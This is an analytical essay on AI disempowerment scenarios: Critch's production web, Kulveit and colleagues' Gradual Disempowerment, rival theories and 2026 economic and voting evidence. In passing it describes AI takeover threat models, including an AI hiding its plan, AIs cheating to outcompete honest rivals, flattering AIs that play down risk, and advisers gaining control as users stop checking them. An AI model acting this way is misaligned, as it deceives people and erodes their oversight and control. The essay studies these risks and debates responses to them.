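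How quickly less scrupulous AIs spread depends on how often companies replace their AIs. If the less scrupulous kind starts with 1% of the market and gains 5% on its rival in each round of replacement, it reaches half the market after 94 rounds. That takes 94 years if companies switch once a year, but less than eight years if they switch every month.

The 5% advantage is the doubtful part of the argument, because fines, lawsuits and lost customers can make the honest AI more profitable, in which case selection removes the cheating ones. Hendrycks therefore includes regulation among the remedies. The argument is strongest where cheating is hard to detect, as it would be in Andon Labs' vending test for an owner who looked only at the bank balance.

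### Critch's odds

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gave humanity a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AIs with general human-level ability and die as a result. He assigned the remaining 50% to what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which automated industries gradually displace the ones that serve people, and everyone dies of pollution, shortages or war. He expected this process to become irreversible most probably between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050.

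Critch confirmed to a LessWrong reader, in the comments on *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*, that the two figures don't overlap. By these estimates, people who survive the first danger still have a 77% chance of dying from the second. The figures are personal judgements, not the output of a model, and they had risen steeply since 2021, when Critch gave at least 10% to a similar race to the bottom between cultures during this century and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single AI.

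Critch had also changed his explanation of why nobody stops the process, and now stressed "successionism", the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were fine with causing human extinction for the sake of some other goal. This answers Christiano's objection differently, because some owners could stop their companies but wouldn't want to. Critch proposes strengthening industries that machines have no use for, such as healthcare and farming, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping people alive. He co-founded a health company for this reason.

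One reader doubted that the slow route would matter, because technology advanced enough for it could kill everyone much sooner. Another noted that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so a small minority of successionists would have to outcompete them or hide what was happening from them.

### How closed is the loop in 2026?

A group of companies could do without human customers only if it had an industrial base that ran without people, and none existed in 2026. The group would also have to reinvest its proceeds instead of paying them to owners, and its software would need a goal it could still pursue when no person was buying.

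Automation had gone furthest in office work. In July a start-up called Skyfall AI announced that it wanted to buy a small software or online retail business for up to a million dollars and let its AI run much of it, including pricing, marketing, customer support and finance (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). The founders had first tested the AI on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a video game about running a theme park. Because Skyfall would own the business, Skyfall's managers could take back control at any time.

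Smaller operators could already use Paperclip, a free program that arranges AI agents into a company with an organisation chart, budgets and points where somebody must approve a decision. Ganglani (2026) spent a weekend trying to build a company without people and concluded in *Paperclip AI Review 2026* that it still needs a person.

The need to review AI work could keep people in such companies, but the cost of reviewing it could also push them out. In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026), Viktor Farcic estimates that he can check about five pieces of AI work a night, so checking a hundred a day would take nineteen more people. A competitor that skipped the checks would save those nineteen salaries, which is much the same temptation that Critch's boards face.

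In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a system that lets a program pay for an online service in the middle of a request, with no account and no human approval. By September 2026, AI agents had made more than 138 million payments on Coinbase's Base blockchain, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

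The sums were tiny. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) counts over 165 million payments across all blockchains, worth a little more than $50 million in total, or an average of about 30 cents. On Base, 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less. The total across all blockchains was about 0.2% of what Anthropic and OpenAI together took in during the third quarter of 2026.

These payments show that software can buy things without waiting for a person, as the production web requires, but not that automated companies trade with each other. The agents bought the use of language models more than anything else, followed by data and search services, so much of the money went to companies with human owners. The money also came from people, since developers kept topping up the agents' wallets. An agent in Alexander's loop would earn its money from other agents, but most of the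 agents in the 2026 figures would probably have stopped buying soon after their developers stopped paying.

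## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover attempt

An agent that stops buying when its developer stops paying is still under somebody's control. Most of the scenarios so far depend on that control failing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people end up with hardly any say in what happens to them, even though control might never fail in any single case. Each company's AI does what the company asked, and no AI tries to take over.

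The six researchers, from Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, posted the paper in January 2025 and presented a version at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. By October 2026 the idea had reached the mainstream press. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

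### The six claims

The argument goes like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly, and nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
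4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich company uses its money to change the law.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with a cup of coffee. Somebody in a rich city can buy one every morning because farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas all work for reasons of their own. The customer has money because somebody pays for her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for work about 60%, so people are at both ends of most transactions. Nobody designed this reliance on people as a safeguard, and it is hard to see how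 much it matters because no large economy has ever existed without it.

States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments to become more responsive. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and they sometimes refuse orders.

Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear too. An idea that AI systems can store and repeat can survive without such a community. The paper's example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. With a few lines of prompting, one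 of Meta's models would take on the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

But needing people's work doesn't necessarily mean treating them well. Slave plantations needed workers badly and kept them by force. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that economies and states have done terrible things, but they argue that even the worst regimes still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic needs. This reliance protects people much less than the coffee example suggests, but it still offers some protection, which full automation would remove.

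### Four pressures to hand over the work

Competition is the most familiar of the four pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it works much as it does in Critch's production web. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Investors also prefer a business that can grow quickly, and a company can copy a model much faster than it can train an accountant.

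Regulation also unintentionally encourages employers to replace people with AI. Suppose a clerk earns 50,000 dollars a year, and payroll taxes, insurance and safety rules cost the employer another 10,000. Software that does the same job costs 55,000 a year to run. The employer saves 5,000 by switching, even though the software costs more than the clerk's wage, and the government loses the payroll tax. Kulveit and colleagues call this a governance gap, because a century of rules has accumulated about employing people and there are very few about employing AI.

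*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the last pressure anticipatory disinvestment, in which expecting AI to replace human workers can help bring that about. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays better than any doctor has little reason to spend ten years learning to read them, and hospitals have little reason to pay for the training. Ten years later there are too few radiologists, so hospitals have to buy the AI even if it is worse than expected.

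Wages might collapse without warning. The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before the last task is automated. Hanson's ranking of jobs had a similar result in 1998. If the model is right, a decade of rising wages would not rule out a later collapse. It would not be evidence for the theory either, since wages would also rise if AI were going to keep helping workers indefinitely.

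### What happens to household demand

If wages shrink, people can buy less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. The size of this effect depends on who owns the capital.

Take an invented economy with 100 households and a yearly income of 100 units. Wages account for 60 of these and income from capital for 40. All the households earn the same wage, but the ten richest own 85% of the capital. The other 90, the ordinary households, therefore receive:

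0.9 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 60

Suppose ordinary households spend 90% of their income and rich ones 40%. Total household spending is then:

0.9 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 70

That matches the American figure of about 70%. The rest goes on investment. (To keep things simple, there is no government and no foreign trade yet.)

If the labour share falls to 10%, wages bring in 10 units and capital brings in 90. If ownership of capital doesn't change, ordinary households receive 0.9 × 10 + 0.15 × 90 = 22.5. To keep their old income of 60, they would have to own about 57% of the capital instead of 15%.

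| Case (all figures invented) | Income of ordinary households | Their spending | Spending of rich households | All household spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60% | 60 | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Labour share 10%, wide ownership | 60 | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Labour share 10%, narrow ownership | 22.5 | 20 | 31 | 51 |

If ownership is wide, demand doesn't change. People have lost the power to strike and their income now depends on a legal title, but companies still have to please them. If ownership is narrow, ten of the hundred households spend more than the other ninety combined. Almost half of the economy's output goes to businesses, for things like factories and data centres, up from less than a third.

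A smaller share of income doesn't necessarily make ordinary households poorer. Their share has fallen from 60 to 22.5 percent, so they are worse off unless the economy has grown about 2.7-fold. If it has grown tenfold, they are almost four times richer, though their share of spending is just as small. This is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. GDP would be growing fast and most people would be living better than their parents did, but less and less of the economy would serve them. Eventually almost all of it might go into running AI systems, for purposes that no person cares about or understands.

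Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs, could happen in several ways. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as Korinek and Stiglitz feared. Companies might also stop supplying a market that has become too small. If a wheelchair factory needs 10 million dollars a year in sales to cover its fixed costs, and its customers can now spend only 8 million, it closes and those customers get no wheelchairs. Or markets might become too fast and complicated for people to make sensible decisions in them. The shortages would be uneven, because anything that consists mostly of machine thinking would be cheap. A family might have any number of virtual worlds to visit but be unable to pay the rent. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor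 influence".

The invented figures probably overstate how much influence people would keep, because all the capital income in them goes to people. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively own themselves, an idea they take from Alexander's "ascended economy". They also expect AI to make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and to recommend purchases to consumers. If a household spends 50,000 dollars a year on whatever its assistant suggests, all of that money counts as consumer demand, even though the household has little say in how it is spent.

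### Why redistribution moves the problem to the state

In theory, the narrow case is easy to fix. A government could tax rich households 37.5 units and give the money to ordinary ones. Ordinary households would again have 60 units and rich ones 40, as they did when wages were high.

Kulveit and colleagues object on political grounds. After the transfer, ordinary households get 63% of their income from the government, which gets almost nothing from them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it depended on taxes from AI profits instead, citizens would lose that economic leverage, and the government could pressure them by threatening to stop the payments. The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which depend on income from oil or other resources and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

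Moravec had proposed much the same transfer in 1993, with voters taxing automated companies and paying themselves pensions. He assumed voters would keep control because robots couldn't vote. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but doubt they would give voters as much control once the government had automated its police and army and could predict protests. Politicians might also depend on AI to recommend which laws to pass, draft them, and interpret existing ones.

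Pensioners are a fair counterexample, since many live mainly on payments from the state and politicians are careful not to upset them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the state still needs those workers. Nobody knows how well this arrangement would last if everyone were a pensioner.

Other repairs have the same drawback of relying more heavily on a system that is itself under pressure. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and believe. If reformers protect people from the state by giving voters more direct control, whoever shapes public opinion gains more control too, and AI may do much of that shaping.

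Damage can also spread without anybody attempting a repair. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence lawmakers and public attitudes. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Such a company could use its platform to make AI more popular, which would make it easier to get a law relaxed and so raise its profits. This doesn't require a plot, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that states compete over AI for strategic reasons and that some people with AI partners would simply like less stigma about it.

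Kulveit and colleagues say the links between the economy, culture and the state are neutral towards human values. If so, these links should let one system correct another as easily as harm it, as happened when governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising. The links therefore can't make things worse by themselves. The conclusion also requires that all three systems come under pressure to replace people at roughly the same time, leaving none able to correct the others.

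The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include mandatory human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI may own, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed. They regard the restrictions mostly as stopgaps, because each one requires giving up something valuable, which tempts people to get around it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

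### What changed from the earlier scenarios

The five questions from the beginning show how far the idea had moved by 2025.

| Question | Single AI of the SL4 stories | Critch's production web | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | One AI | Automated companies | Companies, governments and private people who each adopt AI |
| Does any AI seek power? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
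| How long does it take? | Days to years | From about a year to decades | No timetable |
| Who holds title? | Proxies and invented people | Companies whose boards have stopped directing them | Mostly people, companies and states |
| What do people still do? | Run errands until the AI can do without them | Buy things until the companies can do without them | Own, buy and vote, with less and less effect |

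The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require an AI that seeks power or a sudden jump in ability. Dropping these assumptions removes the parts of the older stories that readers found hardest to believe, such as the week of molecular engineering. It also removes the most obvious remedy, which is to stop or correct systems that act against their owners. Somebody who discovered Sable's plan could switch Sable off, and Christiano told Critch that better alignment would keep companies loyal to their owners. In gradual disempowerment, however, every AI may already be doing what its owner wants.

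"Gradual Disempowerment" gives competition the same role it had in Hanson's market for uploads and Critch's production web. It mainly adds culture and the state. Critch's story was about industry, and governments appeared in it mostly as regulators that failed. In "Gradual Disempowerment", a government can also become less responsive to people for reasons internal to the state.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to disprove than the earlier scenarios about one AI with a plan. Those scenarios would be wrong if, for example, the AI couldn't earn money or nobody would work for it, whereas a slow loss of influence has no date, villain or decisive event to check.

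### The ancestors it names

The paper credits earlier writers for much of this in its related-work section. It quotes the passage on "whimpers" from Bostrom's 2002 essay and cites Alexander on closed loops of companies, Christiano on measurable goals, Hendrycks on selection, Millidge on the English aristocracy, three works by Critch, and work by Korinek and Stiglitz. It also cites Hanson's *The Age of Em* and his recent essays on "cultural drift", the idea that cultures are losing the feedback that used to weed out harmful habits. The acknowledgements thank Carl Shulman, who had argued in the comments under both Christiano's post and Critch's.

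That section cites no work on AI from before 2002. Kulveit and colleagues do not mention Moravec, Hanson's papers from the 1990s, the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, or Yudkowsky. They cite a 2021 conference paper by Dominic Leggett for the idea that companies already behave like machines with a single purpose, rather than Stross, who had been saying it since 2001.

These omissions partly reflect academic habit, since researchers rarely cite mailing lists. Leaving out Yudkowsky also makes sense, because the paper contrasts its scenario with the sudden takeover he described. Omitting Moravec is more regrettable, because the paper's argument about the state reads almost like a reply to him.

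### Three neighbouring theories

A year before Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually. The paper distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are abrupt events such as a superintelligence turning on people, from "accumulative" risks, which build up through many smaller disruptions. Each disruption weakens society a little more, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

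The example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income hasn't worked well, because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and household devices have many security flaws. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, nobody trusts official information, and regional wars grow into larger ones.

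In Kasirzadeh's scenario, systems break down on a day the survivors could name. In gradual disempowerment, they keep working, perhaps better than ever, but for somebody or something else. The two scenarios therefore call for different remedies. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network might well notice a fragile power grid, but it would find less to report in a prosperous country where votes had stopped mattering.

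Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere within weeks, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to predict, and replies that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for careful monitoring. This reply would be more convincing if Kasirzadeh said roughly where the danger thresholds are, but the paper leaves that for later work.

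"Anarchy as Architect", by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), covers far more than AI. It is about states, which have no government above them (the "anarchy" of the title). Kulveit and colleagues quote its central argument that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. A technology that looks beneficial can therefore make people worse off if it gives unequal societies an advantage over more equal ones.

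This matters for any country that hopes to opt out. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One limits AI to protect its citizens' influence and grows by 3% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 6%. After 24 years the second economy is twice the size of the first, and it can probably afford a much larger army. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the strongest economies could therefore belong to the countries whose people have the least power. They take this mechanism from MacInnes and co-authors and also apply it to companies and cultures.

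The most similar argument is in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025) that compares AI that can replace workers to oil. Some countries rich in natural resources have very poor citizens, partly because a government that can fund itself from a mine or an oil field gains little by building schools. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason.

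In Drago and Laine's account, the harm comes from powerful people and institutions, who stay in control, at least for a good while, and stop investing in everyone else. In the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the powerful may lose control too. Drago and Laine also leave out extinction. When a LessWrong reader pointed this out, one of them answered that most of their intended readers weren't on LessWrong, and that the case for acting held up with "merely catastrophic risks". But the differences between the two accounts shouldn't be exaggerated. An earlier essay that went into Drago and Laine's series, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, includes a note complaining that many readers had taken it to be about inequality between people, when it was also about humanity's position as a whole.

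The comparison with oil can be checked against real countries, which have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had the same ruler for decades. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and is one of the best-run democracies in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service long before it found oil, and that this is true of few other countries.

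These cases are evidence against the strongest version of the argument about the state. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them, and good institutions seem to help a great deal if they were in place before the oil wealth. But all these countries still needed human soldiers, officials and police, which an automated state might not, so their record can't show how such a state would behave.

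### Labour share and delegation in 2026

The US labour share fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7% in the third, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter alone (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

That is the direction Kulveit and colleagues predicted, but the fall began long before AI could have caused it. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and was still 63.9% in early 2000. A chart accompanying *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So between seven and ten of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 were lost before companies could buy a useful language model.

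Extrapolating doesn't help either, because the result depends heavily on the period used. The labour share would fall to the invented example's 10% in about a century at its average pace since 2000, but in about 21 years at its pace in the first three quarters of 2026.

Other figures in the same release count against the idea that AI was already replacing workers on a large scale. Total hours worked didn't change in the third quarter and had grown by 0.4% a year since the end of 2019. Over the past year, output per hour rose 2.4% and real hourly pay rose 0.7%, so workers were slightly better off but received a smaller share of what they produced. This is consistent with an early stage of relative disempowerment, but also with an ordinary boom in which profits grew faster than wages.

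The long decline also raises a problem for the theory. Kulveit and colleagues describe the labour share as having stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. The Bureau's series has fallen by more than 13 points since 1960, though it isn't directly comparable because it covers only nonfarm businesses. Consumer spending nevertheless stayed at around 70% of GDP, so households must have been paying for more of it out of pensions, dividends, benefits and debt. A moderate fall in the labour share evidently doesn't reduce household demand by much. In the invented example, household demand dropped to 51 only after a very large fall in the labour share, with no help from the state.

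Kulveit and colleagues recognise that the labour share is too crude a measure. They want statisticians to record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. For culture, they would measure how much popular content people still create, how many people have close relationships with AI, and how well models can persuade people or invent ideologies. For politics, they suggest measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

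In 2026 most of these measures were still only proposals. Automatic payments on blockchains are only a tiny part of the figure for unsupervised spending. The tests that AI companies run don't make up for this. Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that companies typically check their models for dangerous knowledge about weapons, hacking ability and signs of a sudden loss of control. Chin lists gradual loss of control as a separate danger. It would be difficult to test for in a laboratory, because it depends on how millions of customers use a model as well as on what the model can do.

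The limited evidence on delegation comes from individual workplaces. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a study of more than 20 companies in four groups of industries, published in April by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Where these companies had introduced AI, employees spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating things by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. The shift to supervision fits the first steps of the theory, in which people move from doing the work to watching it. But a supervisor who understands the work and can stop it may have more influence than the operator had, and a study of so few companies can't show which way the wider economy is going.

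Whether supervisors keep that influence depends on how closely they look. In an August position paper, also reported by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people pay less attention when an AI agent repeatedly asks for their approval, and that long reliance on automation may wear away the skills they need to supervise it. If they are right, counting the decisions made by AI would miss much of people's loss of influence, because a company whose managers approved every proposal without reading it would still be counted as run by people.

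## Would people notice and resist?

Most of the economic scenarios leave people little room to object, though even a manager who approves every proposal unread might do so on learning where the approvals were leading. Yudkowsky's 2008 version gives people about a week. Sable hides what it is doing, so nobody knows there is anything to resist. Critch's directors know that they are losing control, but a board that slows down alone loses business to companies that don't. In *AI 2027*, people are mostly pleased with Agent-5 until the AIs kill them. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence too gradually for any particular day to stand out as the time to object, and the economy, culture and the state become less able to correct one another.

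Moravec was an exception, since he expected voters to tax the automated companies.

If an AI were that fast or secretive, almost no public could stop it. The other scenarios depend more on how people behave, and people have often resisted technologies that made others rich.

### Jedlička's critique of the gradual scenarios

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that writers on gradual disempowerment have left out this kind of refusal. He credits the scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh with bringing politics and culture into the subject, but thinks they use the social sciences only superficially.

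His main complaint is that every feedback loop in both scenarios makes things worse, as when a company grows rich from AI, buys influence and uses it to grow richer. Feedback can also limit harm. For example, layoffs might anger voters, who then elect a government that restricts automation, which slows the layoffs.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose AI automates 2% of today's jobs this year. If each year's automation speeds up the next, so that the share automated grows by 10% a year, AI will have taken every job within 19 years. If a backlash instead shrinks that yearly share by 10% a year, AI will never take more than a fifth of today's jobs.

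Jedlička also objects that people in these scenarios are mostly passive. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes over AI, attempts to poison training data, and the demands of striking Hollywood writers in 2023. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

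He attributes both omissions to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through. Different societies may decide differently. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

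People in the same country may also disagree about AI in their private lives. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children quickly grew attached to robots that offered touch and warmth, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults who grew up with such machines might defend them. Others might find it unbearable to live with a machine whose judgment is always better than their own, since people who feel a freedom is threatened often try to regain it.

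He somewhat overstates how peaceful the two scenarios are. Kasirzadeh's ends in riots and wars. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect automated police to prevent it. Neither scenario includes a conflict that improves the outcome.

There is also more historical evidence that people will fight new technology than that they can stop it. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and power looms stayed in use. Jedlička himself notes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect.

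Kulveit and colleagues could add that resistance gets harder as people become less necessary, because a strike works only if somebody needs the strikers. As a crude model, let a be the share of work that AI does. People's motive to resist grows with a, and their power to resist shrinks with it:

resistance = a × (1 − a)

This gives 0.09 when AI does 10% of the work, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. Past the halfway point, people grow angrier but achieve less. Votes don't depend on work in quite this way, so a democracy might be able to resist for longer. But if the model is right, Jedlička's objection is strongest early on, when people still have most of their power but little to complain about.

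### The social singularity

Jedlička proposes distinguishing the technological singularity, a threshold in AI itself, from the social singularity, a break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Most writers treat the two as one event.

Believing a prediction can affect whether it comes true. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. With AI, the effect could be the opposite, because if enough people believe that superintelligence will ruin them, they may stop anyone from building it.

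Jedlička reserves the term for responses strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, which excludes ordinary protest. Such responses can also make things worse. A student who gives up radiology because they expect AI to do it soon makes that replacement more likely. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence first may speed up its own development.

Jedlička doesn't predict when such a break might come or who would win. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that the world might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts "out of the blue". This makes his theory about as hard to disprove as the one he criticises, because a quiet decade would be consistent with both.

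### Advisers who would warn their owners

Another objection is that people could resist gradual disempowerment without protesting, just by acting in their own interest. When Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the danger would mostly disappear if engineers could reliably make an AI do what its user wants. People would then ask their AIs for advice. A shareholder might ask whether a new company structure would eventually lead to her losing control, hear that it would, and vote against it.

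David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, called this an obvious objection that they hadn't directly addressed.

Shulman had already argued against Critch that honest AI advisers would warn leaders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a later post on the same forum, adds that only a few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies, so they ought to be able to agree on a remedy. It also argues that the danger would grow slowly enough for people to study it and respond with AI's help. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

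The argument applies only to people who already have shares or high office, and the post acknowledges that everyone else could lose their influence. An honest adviser might have to tell a warehouse worker that they could do nothing useful about it.

The reply is that powerful people, like Critch's boards, may each gain by delegating, whatever their advisers tell them. Suppose each of 100 companies can gain 10 by letting AI decide without its directors. Each company that does so also costs the group 20 in lost control, spread evenly. Its own share of that damage is only 0.2, so an honest adviser has to report that delegating pays:

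10 − 20 ÷ 100 = 9.8

Suppose each of 100 companies can gain 10 by delegating to AI, but doing so causes 20 in damage, shared equally among all the companies. If all 100 delegate, each gains 10 and loses 20. But each bears only 0.2 of the damage it causes, so delegating pays whatever the others do. With only three companies, each would bear 6.7 of the damage it caused, so delegating would still pay. A warning that they will all end up worse off is correct but doesn't change any company's best choice. An agreement not to delegate would, and three companies could reach one far more easily than 100.

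Duvenaud thinks the answer depends on how hard it is for people to coordinate. If it is very hard, they might walk into a trap "with eyes wide open". He isn't certain that it will be, and asks whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In an arms race, for example, brilliant AI diplomats might find a treaty that people had missed, but they might also compete to make threats they couldn't take back.

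Another participant compared two rival teams of people and AIs. One asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week, and the other asks for the same thing, provided that its people stay in charge. The participant expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. Greenblatt replied, much as Christiano had replied to Critch, that the second team's AI could compete just as hard and that looking after people would cost little. He estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of world output.

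Greenblatt thought they disagreed about whether control requires a single sacrifice or continuing ones. A team that gives up 10% of its strength once still has 90% a year later, while one that gives up 1% every week has 59%.

*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that companies and governments will have AI advisers too, and probably better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces expensive lawyers, but might be able to outwit them because they are human. A cheap model would probably lose to the best model the company could afford. The company's AIs would also share one goal and all their information, while millions of personal advisers would have different goals. The post proposes a state that strengthens its citizens, but the state is one of the institutions that gradual disempowerment would weaken. A commenter proposed a public assembly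 in which every citizen has an equally capable AI representative.

All this assumes people would want honest advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers the opposite case, in which customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the risk, so companies sell those. The few people who use truthful AIs sound as if they are attacking everyone else. Even rulers who saw the problem might fail to reach an agreement, because no country would let a rival's AI inspect its own AI for hidden loyalties. The post describes this scenario as more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because the companies' own staff would have strong reasons to want the truth.

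An honest adviser can also gain power over someone who stops checking its answers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only talk gains control at the rate its user stops second-guessing it. A safety test before release that found no single answer could do much harm would miss this gradual gain. A director who at first checks every recommendation, and each month checks 10% fewer than the month before, would check 8% of them after two years.

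In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of the paper used the British monarchy to show how power can become merely formal. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter replied that this change took a civil war, a beheading and several revolutions. That history is good evidence against a smooth, unnoticed decline, but it also counts against relying on warnings, because Charles I knew that Parliament was taking his power and still lost the fight to keep it.

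### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters resisted the AI industry's construction of data centres. CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict such construction, and the industry lost 40 of them.

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts five full bans and twelve partial ones among the measures that passed. Some Ohio towns, for example, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The exception among the 41 was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

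These votes are good evidence that the public won't simply stand by. People organised, used an ordinary legal process and won almost everywhere. Opposition also extended beyond a few towns. In a poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio also elected a senator, Sherrod Brown, who had called his opponent "the face of data centers".

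But voters mostly worried about data centres' noise and their use of water, electricity and land. The voters' motives hardly matter to Jedlička's argument about feedback, since a town that refuses a data centre because of the noise still slows the growth of AI slightly. The motives do matter a great deal to whether people would notice a loss of influence, because someone can vote against a data centre over its noise and, without contradiction, let an AI manage their savings.

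A local ban also doesn't stop a developer from building in the next county, and Ohio already had more than 200 data centres. If enough places refused new ones, the shortage of computing power could slow automation everywhere, but forty local votes aren't enough to tell how close the country was to that point.

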